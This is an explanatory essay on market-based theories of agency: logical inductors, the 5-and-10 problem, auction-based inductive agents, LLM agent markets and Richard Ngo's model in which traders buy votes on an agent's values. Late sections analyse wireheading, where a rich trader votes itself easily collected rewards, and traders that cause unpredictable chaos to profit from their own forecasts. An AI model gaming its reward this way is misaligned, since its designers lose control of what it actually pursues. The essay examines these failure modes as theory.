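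### What selection would reward in a mind

If traders must spend to pursue their goals, a complete market rewards patience as well as accuracy. A trader that never spends has in effect a discount factor of 1, so it has an advantage over every trader with a goal that costs money. LIA already contains such traders, including those that reinvest all their winnings. Suppose a value-carrying trader forecasts as well as one of them and bets in the same way, but spends 5% of its wealth each round. Its wealth relative to the other's would halve about every 13 or 14 rounds. Adding values to LIA without changing anything else would therefore shift influence to programs that want nothing except money. (Whether a value can protect a small share is a separate question.)

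Applied to a person, the index predicts that long-term ambitions will gradually crowd out immediate pleasures, even when the ambitions rest on somewhat worse forecasts. Yet most people keep their appetites all their lives. One possible reason is that the parts of a mind can't sell their future income. In the economic model, traders receive new resources every round, but a vanishing trader still ends up with almost nothing to spend because it has already promised its income to others. Hunger, by contrast, regains its influence every day, however often the person gave in to it the day before.

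A mind is also unlikely to have complete markets. People never get a clear test of many beliefs that affect their decisions, such as beliefs about how a different career would have gone. Like the optimistic saver, an optimistic part of the mind could keep its influence on such questions because more accurate parts have no way to profit from its errors.

The index also assumes that each trader's patience stays constant and that the process runs for a very long time. In a network that is still training, a part's beliefs or patience may change before a small difference in the index matters. In the coin example, the better forecaster still had a one in six chance of being ahead after 400 rounds. People rarely make an important choice that many times under the same conditions.

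The most serious difference is that a part of a mind may spend nothing when it satisfies a goal, as with shards. In that case, the term ln(β) drops out of the index and patience brings no advantage. Anyone who applies the market selection results to a mind therefore has to specify what a part spends when it satisfies a goal and where its income comes from.

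## Can traders earn money by choosing actions?

If an agent follows the obvious rule of taking the action with the best expected outcome according to a logical inductor's prices, a rich trader can keep it on a bad action forever without losing any money. An auction in which programs pay for the right to choose the action avoids this problem.

### Bets that depend on an action

To compare actions, the agent needs a price for success conditional on taking action A. Traders can build this conditional bet from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes A" costs 50 cents and a share of "the agent takes A and succeeds" costs 30 cents. The market's probability of success conditional on A is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the second statement for 30 cents and sell 0.6 of a share of the first, also for 30 cents.

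The trader gains 40 cents if the agent takes A and succeeds, and loses 60 cents if the agent takes A and fails. If the agent does something else, both statements are false and the bet is void, so nobody owes anything.

### The 5 and 10 problem

Suppose an agent that wants money can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. It is surprisingly hard to guarantee that it takes the 10. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes how the agent's reasoning can go wrong. The agent knows that it maximizes money, infers that if it took the 5 then 5 must be the larger amount, and so takes the 5.

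*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that conditional prices can fail in a similar way. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10. It takes the 5 only if the market's expected reward is higher conditional on the 5 than on the 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor built much like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. Every round, this trader bets that the reward will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and almost zero if it takes the 10. Nobody else has enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The bet on the 5 was accurate and the bet on the 10 is void, so the trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

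A trader that knows the truth can't correct the price. It can buy a bet on the reward from taking the 10 for almost nothing, but the agent never takes the 10, so the bet is always void. Since nobody can profit, these prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. Somebody lost money when "1+1=2" was too cheap, but here the error prevents the event that would expose it. A trader's starting wealth can therefore permanently determine what the agent does.

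In a comment on Garrabrant's post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat noted that the problem disappears in this case if the market obeys propositional logic and immediately prices proved statements at 1 dollar, because the agent can prove that taking the 10 gives a reward of 1. The problem returns when the agent can learn the consequences of its actions only from experience. Eisenstat also called the rich trader a worst-case assumption, which researchers make because the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely. The example proves that the agent can get stuck, but not that it usually would.

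Another commenter suggested giving money to traders that bet on every action being reasonably likely. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes took the 10.

### Why forced exploration is not enough

Garrabrant considers an agent that takes an action whenever the market gives that action a probability below some small number ε. The rich trader now loses money on its false bets, and the agent ends up taking the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds.

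But an agent that makes many decisions may not survive taking a terrible action every so often. An action taken as an experiment can also have different effects from the same action taken by policy, particularly when someone is trying to predict the agent. In Garrabrant's example of this, the reward is

(dollars taken + 100 × q) / 1000,

where q is the market's probability that the agent takes the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get 0.105, and one that reliably took the 10 would get 0.010. The market can't tell when the agent will experiment, so q is the same whichever action an experiment tries, and the 10 always seems to be worth 0.005 more. The agent learns to take the 10 and misses most of the available reward.

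A standard theory of learning from advisers has a related weakness. Under this theory, the agent should minimize regret, which here means how much more it would have earned by always following the best adviser. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) give an example in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 per round but has a regret of 0.25 per round. An agent that always takes the second earns only 0.25 per round but has no regret, so by the theory's standard it does better.

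In an interview with AXRP (2023), Oesterheld traced the problem to the assumption that the option not taken would have paid the same amount if the agent had chosen it. This assumption can be false when the environment responds to predictions of the agent.

### Agents that follow kept promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on the rewards that other options would have given. In each round, an agent picks one option from a finite set and sees only that option's reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize only the current round's reward.

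The agent considers a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two requirements.

The first is that it does not overestimate. The average of

estimate − reward

over all rounds so far must have no positive limit, however small. Estimates can be too high for a long time, but the average excess has to disappear.

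The second requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate. If a hypothesis does this only finitely often, the agent owes it nothing. If it does so infinitely often, the agent needs evidence for turning it down, and can get that only by testing the hypothesis, which means taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is

the sum, over all test rounds so far, of (reward − promise).

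In the rounds where the agent turns the hypothesis down, this record must fall without limit.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or ensure that no promise exceeds its estimate by always estimating 1. An agent that meets both requirements solves the original 5 and 10 problem. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 earns 1 in every test, so its record never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and must estimate 1 from some point on. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10 in nearly every round.

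The agent needs promises because, as Oesterheld and colleagues show, it isn't enough to repeat whatever has been followed by high rewards, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. Suppose the agent can choose between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in poor rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in rich ones. One policy always takes the larger reward. Another takes the smallest reward above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, the first policy can come with a promise of 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and the agent judges it by whether it earns the promised reward.

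This matters for accounts of the mind, such as shard theory, in which reward directly strengthens whatever produced it. Such a mind could come to favor habits that happened to be active when things went well, even if they didn't help.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has an amount of wealth, which starts at zero, and bids

the smaller of its promise and its wealth.

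The hypothesis with the highest bid wins. The agent takes the option the winner recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round n.

For example, suppose a red box is always empty and a blue box always contains 50 cents. Hypothesis Red recommends the red box and promises 90 cents. Hypothesis Blue recommends the blue box and promises 50 cents. Red has built up $1.50 and Blue 50 cents, and the allowances are now small enough to ignore.

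| Round | Red's wealth | Red's bid | Blue's wealth | Blue's bid | Box taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Red | $0 |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Red | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Blue | $0.50 |

In the second round, Red still promises 90 cents but can bid only 60. By the third round it has no money and Blue wins. Blue pays 50 cents, gets 50 cents back and can keep winning.

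The agent's estimates of 90, 60 and 50 cents exceeded the rewards by a total of $1.50, which is what Red lost. The auction meets the first requirement because each overestimate comes out of some hypothesis's wealth, and wealth never falls below zero, so the total overestimate can't exceed the allowances paid so far. With the allowances above, that limit is about $12.31 after 1,000 rounds, or 1.2 cents per round, and the average keeps shrinking toward zero.

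The auction meets the second requirement because each hypothesis receives an unlimited allowance over time. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have too little wealth to bid its full promise. A promise is never more than 1 dollar, so the hypothesis must have lost all but at most a dollar of its allowance in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

The rich trader's trick in the conditional market, betting against the 10, doesn't work in the auction. A hypothesis there can stop the agent from taking the 10 only by winning with a different recommendation. Suppose a hypothesis that favors the 5 has 100 dollars, promises 1 dollar every round and wins all ties. It pays 1 dollar a round and gets 50 cents back, so after 199 rounds it has 50 cents left. A rival that recommends the 10 can then win with slightly more than 50 cents.

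### What a BRIA learns

The main theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues describe how well every BRIA does in the long run if its list includes all efficiently computable hypotheses.

If an efficient program can pick an option in each round that gives at least some known reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those known amounts. In the regret example above, an agent that doesn't randomize gets 0.75 whenever it takes the first option and 0.25 whenever it takes the second, so a BRIA learns to take the first. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because once the prediction is fixed, the second option never gives a smaller reward than the first. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem. In such problems, BRIAs generally follow evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the action that would be the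 best news.

The theorem on lotteries covers options with random payoffs. If the payoffs are independent and an efficient program can compute their expected values, the agent's average reward will almost surely be at least the average of those expected values. This is because a hypothesis can recommend the lottery and promise 1 cent less than its expected value. That hypothesis gains 1 cent per test on average, so its record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

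The same holds for payoffs that are fixed by mathematics but too hard to predict. Suppose that in each round, the agent can take 60 cents or bet on a new, very distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 dollar if the digit is 1. If no feasible method predicts these digits better than chance, a BRIA learns to take the 60 cents. It would learn to bet if the alternative were 40 cents.

The folk theorem concerns two BRIAs that play a game against each other. In the long run, each BRIA's average reward is at least the most it could guarantee itself by always taking the same action, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than its guaranteed amount, there is a pair of BRIAs whose frequencies of play are as close to that pattern as we like.

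In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, suppose both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees only 0.3, so some pairs of BRIAs cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. In the construction behind the proof, both agents estimate a value between 0.3 and 0.7, such as 0.5, and usually cooperate. Occasionally, one of them tests hypotheses that promise more than its estimate, and the other defects in those rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 therefore gets only 0.3 when tested, so its record keeps falling.

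Other pairs of BRIAs defect almost all the time. The theorem shows which behavior is compatible with the two requirements, but it does not predict what agents running the auction would do. A mind could meet this standard of rationality and still be stuck in a pattern that is bad for it, because it happened to test the alternatives when they went badly.

### What wealth does in the auction

The auction can skip some of the programs on its list, whereas LIA has to run them all. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth, so once one has bid 50 cents, the agent doesn't need to work out what hypotheses with less than 50 cents would recommend. Wealth therefore affects what the agent thinks about as well as what it does. The version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyze uses a simpler rule and skips only the hypotheses that have not yet received an allowance.

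With that saving, the agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. It still needs some extra time, because a hypothesis with enough time to compute the agent's choice could always recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which breaks the second requirement whenever the agent's own estimate stays below 1.

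More wealth doesn't always mean more influence in the auction either. No bid can exceed 1 dollar, so a hypothesis with 100 dollars has no more influence over the current action than one with 1 dollar. The extra money only lets it be wrong more often before it loses control. Going broke is also temporary in the auction, while bankruptcy in LIA is permanent.

But recovery can be extremely slow. With the allowances above, it would take about 4,550 rounds for hypothesis 3 to accumulate a dollar, and about 10^43 for hypothesis 10. As in LIA, a hypothesis's position on an arbitrary list can matter more than its merit for longer than any real mind exists.

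The auction also lacks much of what LIA provides. A BRIA estimates its own reward but has no prices for other statements, and the auction pays nothing for an insight that doesn't affect the current choice. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger standard could also give the agent coherent beliefs.

### Plans with several steps

Many useful actions lead to a reward only after later actions, so a BRIA has no reason to open a door today to take a prize tomorrow. Older market-based learning systems handle this by letting programs pay each other. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* traces the idea from John Holland's "bucket brigade" in the 1980s to Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of 1999, and gives a general version. As in the BRIA auction, no program can bid more than its wealth, and the highest bidder acts. But the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and later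 receives the next winner's bid in addition to any reward.

Suppose one program pays 50 cents for the right to act and opens a door, which brings no reward. A second program pays the first program 80 cents to take over and collects a prize worth 1 dollar. The first gains 30 cents and the second gains 20, so both profit from a plan they carried out together.

How much each program earns now depends on competition. Suppose a plan will pay $15 if a coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails. The program that starts the plan can compute only the plan's average value, $10, and keeps bidding that amount after the flip. If the coin lands heads, another program can take over the plan for $10.10 and collect the $15. The first program then gets $10.10 after heads and $5 after tails, an average of $7.55, so it can't afford to pay more than that to start a plan worth $10. If several programs compete to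 take over, they bid the price after heads up toward $15, and the first program's average income rises toward $10.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, studied this dependence with language models that bid to work on successive steps of a task. Michael Chang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that such a market can support the best overall policy, but their result assumed that every agent competes with an exact copy of itself. Identical agents bid away all their profit. Gemp and colleagues found that a sole bidder offers as little as possible, which leaves nothing to reward the agents that did the earlier steps. When agents were similar but not identical, they stayed profitable and the market solved more tasks than central coordination did. An agent's wealth in such a market reflects its advantage over its closest rival, so a part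 of a mind could do indispensable work and still have little wealth if another part could do the same work.

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), wealth determines which agents survive. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and a fixed bid. Agents pay a regular rent, and the system removes those whose wealth falls below zero and makes altered copies of the richest. A new agent's bid is slightly higher than its competitors' bids, so it wins the first auction it can enter, much as a BRIA must test a hypothesis that promises more. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run and averaged 43.9% across runs. A single agent without the limit scored 51.9%.

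The auction accounted for only part of the gains. On financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and 26.0% without new variants of failed ones. Fixed bids determined which agents acted, so wealth mainly affected which agents were kept and copied.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* gives reasons for caution about such systems in general. Trying out large numbers of simple agents is much less efficient than gradient descent, and the system must store many agents that it rarely uses. The survey says the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results, including a proof that such markets give the best policy a fair chance, as the BRIA requirements do for single decisions. It shows that a market can exactly reproduce the output of a standard kind of neural network by giving money only to agents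 that perform the network's calculations. As with the market that fits any logical inductor, this doesn't show that the network learned through trade.

### One reward for every hypothesis

All the hypotheses in a BRIA earn their money from the same reward, which something outside the auction has to define. They compete over how to get this reward and have no say in whether it is worth getting. (Traders that set the reward themselves need a different design.)

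Suppose the reward counts only money earned, and hypothesis 1 always recommends watering a garden, which earns nothing. Its rival earns 50 cents a round and bids that amount. Each time hypothesis 1 outbids the rival, it loses more than 50 cents. In a million rounds its allowance adds up to about $14.39, enough to water the garden 28 times. If the designer changed the reward to count watering, hypothesis 1 would become rich and its rival poor, although neither would contain any new information about gardens or money.

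The systems of Qi and colleagues and Gemp and colleagues have the same limit, because every agent's money ultimately comes from a score or payment for the finished task. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* suggests replacing the fixed reward with "consumers" that bid for the outcomes they want. The whole system's values would then depend on how much money each consumer had to spend. Success at forecasting would affect those values only if consumers had to earn their money by predicting well.

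## What if wealth also buys a vote on what the agent values?

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work independently on the theory of agency, has proposed a model in which traders also decide what counts as a reward. It combines a prediction market like LIA's, an auction like a BRIA's, and an election in which traders pay for votes. Ngo calls the model messy, credits most of its ideas to others, especially Garrabrant and Demski, and proves no theorems about it.

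### One purse for bets, actions and votes

Traders in the model can take part in the market, the auction and the election at the same time, and they spend from the same wealth in all three.

| Traders earn money by | Traders spend money on |
|---|---|
| Predicting what the agent will observe | Bids to control the agent's actions for a fixed number of steps |
| Taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value | Votes on which actions earn reward and which states have value |
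| | The computation that their trades require |

As in LIA, new traders keep arriving, and simpler ones tend to come first. Unlike in LIA, traders are charged for computation, and a trader that can't pay stops computing. The charge also gives traders a reason to merge. If two traders each earn 10 cents a day and each pay 6 cents for the same weather calculation, they keep 8 cents between them. A single trader that made both sets of bets would pay for the calculation once and keep 14 cents.

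The combination of bets and votes resembles a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*. Hanson argued that democracies fail because they don't pool information, which prediction markets do well. In his system, citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare, and markets would pick the policies likely to raise it. Ngo's model differs in that a trader that keeps losing bets can no longer afford a vote, whereas Hanson's citizens would keep their votes even if they lost every bet.

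### Why earners would set the values

Ngo concludes that the agent's values will come mostly from traders that earn money by predicting and acting, and that these traders will mostly vote for values stated in the concepts they already use.

Suppose one trader forecasts a friend's behavior by tracking promises and grudges, and another by estimating hormone levels. If the first earns more, the agent is more likely to end up valuing kept promises than a particular hormone level. The first trader already tracks promises, so it can use them to judge outcomes with little extra computation.

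Letting wealth buy votes on values could explain how a person's values change when their picture of the world does. Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* describes a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. To keep that goal unchanged, the believer would have to maintain a whole worldview that no longer helps them predict anything. In the market, traders that relied on the old worldview would lose money and eventually their votes.

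The first conclusion also assumes that a trader that earns a lot will vote, but it may not. A trader that wants only money will vote only if the vote makes it richer. A trader that cares about an outcome may vote for it at a loss, but then it has less money for later votes.

### A toy case

Suppose an agent has 10 free hours a week and two traders, one that values gardening and one that values music. Both start with 50 dollars. Every week they bet on whether it will rain on Saturday, using Kelly's formula to size their bets. After Saturday, each spends a tenth of its money on votes, and the agent divides the 10 hours between gardening and music in proportion to the votes. It rains on three Saturdays in four. The garden trader always gives rain a probability of 75%, while the music trader always gives it 50%.

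| Week | Saturday | Garden trader's money before voting | Music trader's money before voting | Hours of gardening | Hours of music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | $60.00 | $40.00 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Rain | $62.31 | $27.69 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Dry | $42.88 | $38.12 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | Rain | $45.77 | $27.13 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

After 20 weeks, 15 of them rainy, the agent spends 9.3 hours a week on gardening. The calculation doesn't depend on whether gardening is worth more than music. If the music trader had been the one with accurate weather forecasts, the agent would spend 9.3 hours a week on music instead.

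The result changes if the garden trader spends a quarter of its money on votes every week while the music trader still spends a tenth. The garden trader gets 7.9 hours in the first week, but its wealth then falls by about 5% a week relative to the music trader's. If it keeps raining three weeks in four, the garden trader gets 5.2 hours a week after 20 weeks and 2.8 after 40. Its heavier spending outweighs its better forecasting, as the survival index would predict.

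Ngo doesn't specify the voting rule, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose that in one week the garden trader spends 8 dollars on votes and the music trader spends 2.

| Voting rule | Hours of gardening |
|---|---|
| Hours divided in proportion to money spent | 8 |
| Majority decides | 10 |
| Random ballot, in which one vote drawn at random decides | 10 with a probability of 80%, otherwise 0 |
| Quadratic voting, in which v votes cost v² dollars, with hours divided in proportion to votes | 6.7 |

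### Votes for rewards that only one trader can collect

A rich trader could vote for a reward it can easily get, collect the reward, and use some of the money to buy more votes. AI researchers call this kind of self-reward wireheading. One critic argued that it would happen by default in Ngo's model.

Ngo replies that rivals would bid up the price of the actions. Suppose a trader spends 20 cents on votes so that humming a tune earns 1 dollar. If every trader can make the agent hum, they will bid nearly a dollar for the chance, and the first trader will lose about 20 cents. To profit, it needs a reward that others can't collect. Suppose its votes instead make solving a puzzle worth a dollar, only it can solve the puzzle, and the best other action earns 30 cents. It can then win control for just over 30 cents, collect the dollar, and gain about 50 cents after paying for its votes. Ngo thinks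 such rewards would be much harder to arrange.

The critic answered that a trader that already had most of the money could choose a task that everyone does perfectly and stay in charge. This seems right if traders can't bid more than they own, as in the BRIA auction, so Ngo's reply works only while the rivals have money. For example, when no rival has more than 10 cents, the rich trader can win the right to hum for 11 cents and gain 69 cents after paying for votes.

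Ngo's second reply is that votes should have diminishing returns, possibly through quadratic voting, where spending 100 times as much buys only 10 times as many votes. The critic agreed that this would help, but noted that good new ideas would also take effect more slowly. Quadratic voting also rewards traders for splitting up. A trader with 100 dollars can buy 10 votes, but 100 copies of it with 1 dollar each can buy 100. It also penalizes mergers, which the charge for computation encourages. Two traders with 50 dollars each can buy about 14 votes in total, but only 10 if they merge.

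Ngo also points out that other traders can still earn money by predicting what the agent will observe. A rich trader could try to cut off this income by making the agent's observations completely predictable, for example by having it sit in a dark room, which Ngo compares to depression. Most other traders would vote against this, so it would work only for a trader that already had a large share of the money.

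### Chaos that only its maker can predict

A trader that controls the agent's actions can also make its own forecasts come true. Another commenter on the model argued that such a trader's best strategy might be to cause as much chaos as possible in a pattern that nobody else can predict.

Suppose a trader controls a light switch and flips it in a pattern that looks random to the others, who give each result a probability of 50%. The trader is certain of every result, so its wealth doubles each round relative to theirs. If it starts with 1% of the money, it has more than half after seven rounds.

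The auction for actions may not stop this. If the traders have $100 between them and the chaotic trader holds half, its next bet wins $16.67. Rivals that could earn $1 by controlling the switch would never bid that much for it.

The other traders can protect themselves by not betting on the switch, or by adopting the market price as their forecast. The market could also forbid traders to bet on events they control, much as sports leagues forbid players to bet on their own matches. But the trader in control is often the best predictor of what the agent will do next, and under such a ban the market would lose that trader's forecasts.

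Paying traders for increases in expected value creates a related problem, because the expectation presumably depends on market prices. Suppose a successful project is worth 50 dollars to the agent, and the trader in control spends 3 dollars on shares that pay out if the project succeeds. If this raises the price from 50 to 60 cents, the agent's expected value rises by 5 dollars. The agent pays the trader 5 dollars, so the trader is ahead even if its shares end up worthless. The older systems in which each program receives the next program's bid are less vulnerable to this, since another program has to provide the money.

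### Monopoly, exploration and subsidies

Ngo doesn't think a theory of agency should rule out takeovers by a single trader, because something similar happens to people. A person may join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right. An agent can also come to expect severe punishment for any experiment, so it never experiments and never learns otherwise. On this view, the designer's task is to choose settings that make takeovers unlikely.

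The critic replied that most real agents avoid this fate, so a model of them should explain how. The critic thought the only real solutions were to make the agent explore at random or to give money to other traders at random, though neither seemed satisfying. If every rival received an allowance of 1 cent a round, then after 100 rounds a rival that had spent nothing could bid a dollar for the right to hum. The BRIA auction relies on allowances for the same reason. But allowances also support traders with bad ideas, and they let traders buy votes without having predicted anything.

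### Fixed drives as subsidized traders

Some human drives, such as hunger, don't seem to depend on how well any part of the mind predicts. The critic argued that a model of learning should therefore separate the fixed reward that shapes the agent during training from the bargaining among its parts, which can continue after training ends.

Ngo would represent fixed drives as subsidized traders. For example, people seem to have a built-in detector of social status connected to their reward system. The model could represent this as a simple trader that cares only about status and receives a lot of money. Ngo thinks this is realistic, since we can think of built-in rewards as fairly unintelligent parts of the mind.

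Suppose we add a status trader to the original toy case. It never bets, and each week it receives $2 and spends it all on votes. In the first week, the three traders spend $12 on votes in total, so the status trader gets 1.7 of the 10 hours. But the other two spend a tenth of their combined money on votes every week and have no income. By week 20 they can spend only $1.35 between them, so the status trader gets 6 hours. If they had earned enough from rewards to replace what they spent, the status trader would have stayed at 1.7 hours.

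Subsidies weaken Ngo's conclusion that the traders who earn money set the agent's values. A designer, or evolution, can use them to give any value a permanent share of the votes, though the size of that share depends on how much money the other traders have.

### Coalitions of subagents

Ngo's model of traders is part of a broader view, coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate. *Coalitional agency* treats goals as subagents that know their situation and protect their own interests. They bargain with one another and with a general drive to make the agent's goals simpler and more systematic. Even an unintelligent subagent can keep a lot of influence if it made a deal early on, as Ngo thinks some childhood goals do in adults. Unlike wealth, this influence doesn't have to be continually earned.

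In 2025, Ngo outlined a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, meaning it applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. It approaches coalitions from two directions.

The first is about what agents that each maximize expected utility would form if they joined together. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under certain assumptions, that the group should maximize a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and every extra cake is worth the same to them. Whoever has more weight in the average gets all the cakes. If their weights are equal, the group doesn't care who gets the cakes, so a tiny bribe could decide who does.

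One reader objected that Alice and Bob should be happy with equal weights. The group would give each cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and if each was equally likely to be cheaper, both could expect more cake than under an even split. Ngo answered that both would then have a reason to lie about their costs, and whoever turned out to be more expensive would have a reason to leave. He therefore thinks subagents would agree on a procedure that gives nobody a reason to cheat, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

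The second direction starts with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs, and goals are predictions so rigid that the brain acts to make them true. Ngo treats clusters of consistent beliefs and goals as subagents. The usual method averages their predictions and gives more weight to confident ones, so a subagent could gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market for beliefs, a BRIA-style auction for actions and a vote for values. A market for values wouldn't work because no later observation shows which values were right.

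Ngo favors a random ballot for the vote, following a proposal by the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord for weighing moral theories. A random ballot encourages compromise. Suppose one subagent has 60% of the votes and another has 40%, and each gives its own favorite plan a value of 1 and the other's favorite 0. If each votes for its own favorite, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.4. If a third plan is worth 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, both gain if they both vote for it. But each also has a reason to start with an extreme demand to win bigger concessions.

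Ngo hypothesizes that the two directions converge, with subagents that bargain over how to make decisions often settling on something like these markets, auctions and votes. He describes the work as vague and tentative. The 2025 version also doesn't specify that subagents buy their votes with trading profits, so it supports the link between wealth and values less directly than the earlier model.

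### Would the subagents merge into one agent?

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group of subagents would have a reason to become a single agent with one utility function. In its example, John and David share a pizza and each can veto any change of topping.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

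Suppose they agree in advance to give up some of these vetoes. Over 100 dinners, the agreement leads them to order anchovy instead of mushroom 10 times and pepperoni instead of anchovy 10 times. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 10 more pepperoni pizzas and 10 fewer mushroom ones, so each gains 10 points. They can choose the probability of giving up each veto so that the two changes balance. Similar agreements remain possible until the pair has a complete ranking of the toppings and so acts like a single agent with a utility function.

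The essay argues for this intuitively, without a rigorous proof, and one of the gaps it acknowledges matters a lot for a market of traders. John and David have to agree on how often they will get each offer, because otherwise there may be no pair of probabilities that looks good to both. But traders bet against each other because they disagree about what will happen. The essay suggests that bets or insurance might solve this problem, but it doesn't show how.

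Another critic of Ngo rejected the claim that capable agents must consist of subagents. A basic chess program has one fixed way of scoring positions and searches for the best move, with no subagents. A more general program that keeps its beliefs separate from a single reward signal has learned a variety of simple games from scratch. The critic also pointed to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialized organisms that behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic expects strong selection to turn subagents into parts of a machine with a single purpose.

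Ngo agrees that coalitions and unified planners would behave alike if they were good enough at planning. Below that level, an agent benefits from parts that think in different terms. If one part proposes a clever, complicated plan, another may warn that plans like this usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw. A unified agent may lose such warnings, much as a merged political party may drop the concerns of one of the old parties.

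This disagreement doesn't settle whether a mind works like Ngo's market. The chess program shows that useful agents don't need subagents, but it doesn't learn new concepts, and that is where Ngo expects coalitions to help. Even if Ngo is right about coalitions, their members could share power by fixed rules that don't depend on wealth.

Other writers accept that a mind has parts but doubt that the parts are equals. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a 2026 response to Ngo, proposes that the whole agent manages some subagents closely and uses them as instruments, while others pursue goals more freely. One commenter was skeptical even of this, and doubted that getting a coffee involves starting an agent-like process in the mind.

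### What a formal version would have to specify

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* shows how much detail a working market needs. For example, it suggests a small regular charge on the program that owns the right to act, so that it can't hold out for a higher price. But its rewards, or the consumers that stand in for them, come from outside the market. In Ngo's model the traders choose the rewards, which leaves several more things to define:

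- Where reward money comes from, and what happens to money that traders spend on votes and computation.
- How votes combine into a reward, how long a vote lasts, and whether copies of a trader can vote separately.
- How the agent judges states of the world that it can't observe. If the traders vote to value a friend's happiness but the market pays only for correct predictions of what the agent sees, making the friend look happy may be enough.
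- How much money each trader starts with and which traders receive subsidies.
- When two traders can merge, and what the merged trader votes for.

The source of reward money affects whether the market's beliefs can be trusted. Suppose the trader in the earlier example, which kept selling "1+1=2" too cheaply, had voted itself a steady reward. It could have covered its losses every day and kept the price wrong forever. A formal version of Ngo's model would need a limit on this income, or a new proof that doesn't depend on finite budgets.

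Ngo considers mergers hard to analyze in general because they depend on how the traders work inside. One commenter suggested that traders too complicated to understand each other could coordinate through a small shared program. Each trader would commit in advance to how it would respond to anything the program decided, and the program would first check that the others had made the same commitment. This could let traders cooperate without merging, but it also requires defining contracts.

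Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take a more formal approach in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, measuring how much groups using different voting rules act as a single agent. This could help compare rules for Ngo's election, though it wouldn't establish who should have the votes. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for mathematics to describe conflicts between an agent and its parts, including cases where the whole gains agency at the parts' expense. Ordinary game theory can nest one game inside another, but it usually treats players and coalitions as different kinds of things.

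In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of running notes, Ngo describes working on a formal theory that defines agents by their goals and boundaries instead of by utility functions and probabilities. Such a theory would have to explain what prices in the prediction market represent, since they represent probabilities in the current model.

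## Why should influence over values follow success at forecasting?

A good forecasting record is evidence that the forecaster's next forecast will be accurate, but not that the forecaster's aims are good. A con artist may predict people better than their friends do, but nobody takes this as a reason to adopt the con artist's goals. A mind would do something similar if its parts could spend their winnings from forecasting on votes about its values.

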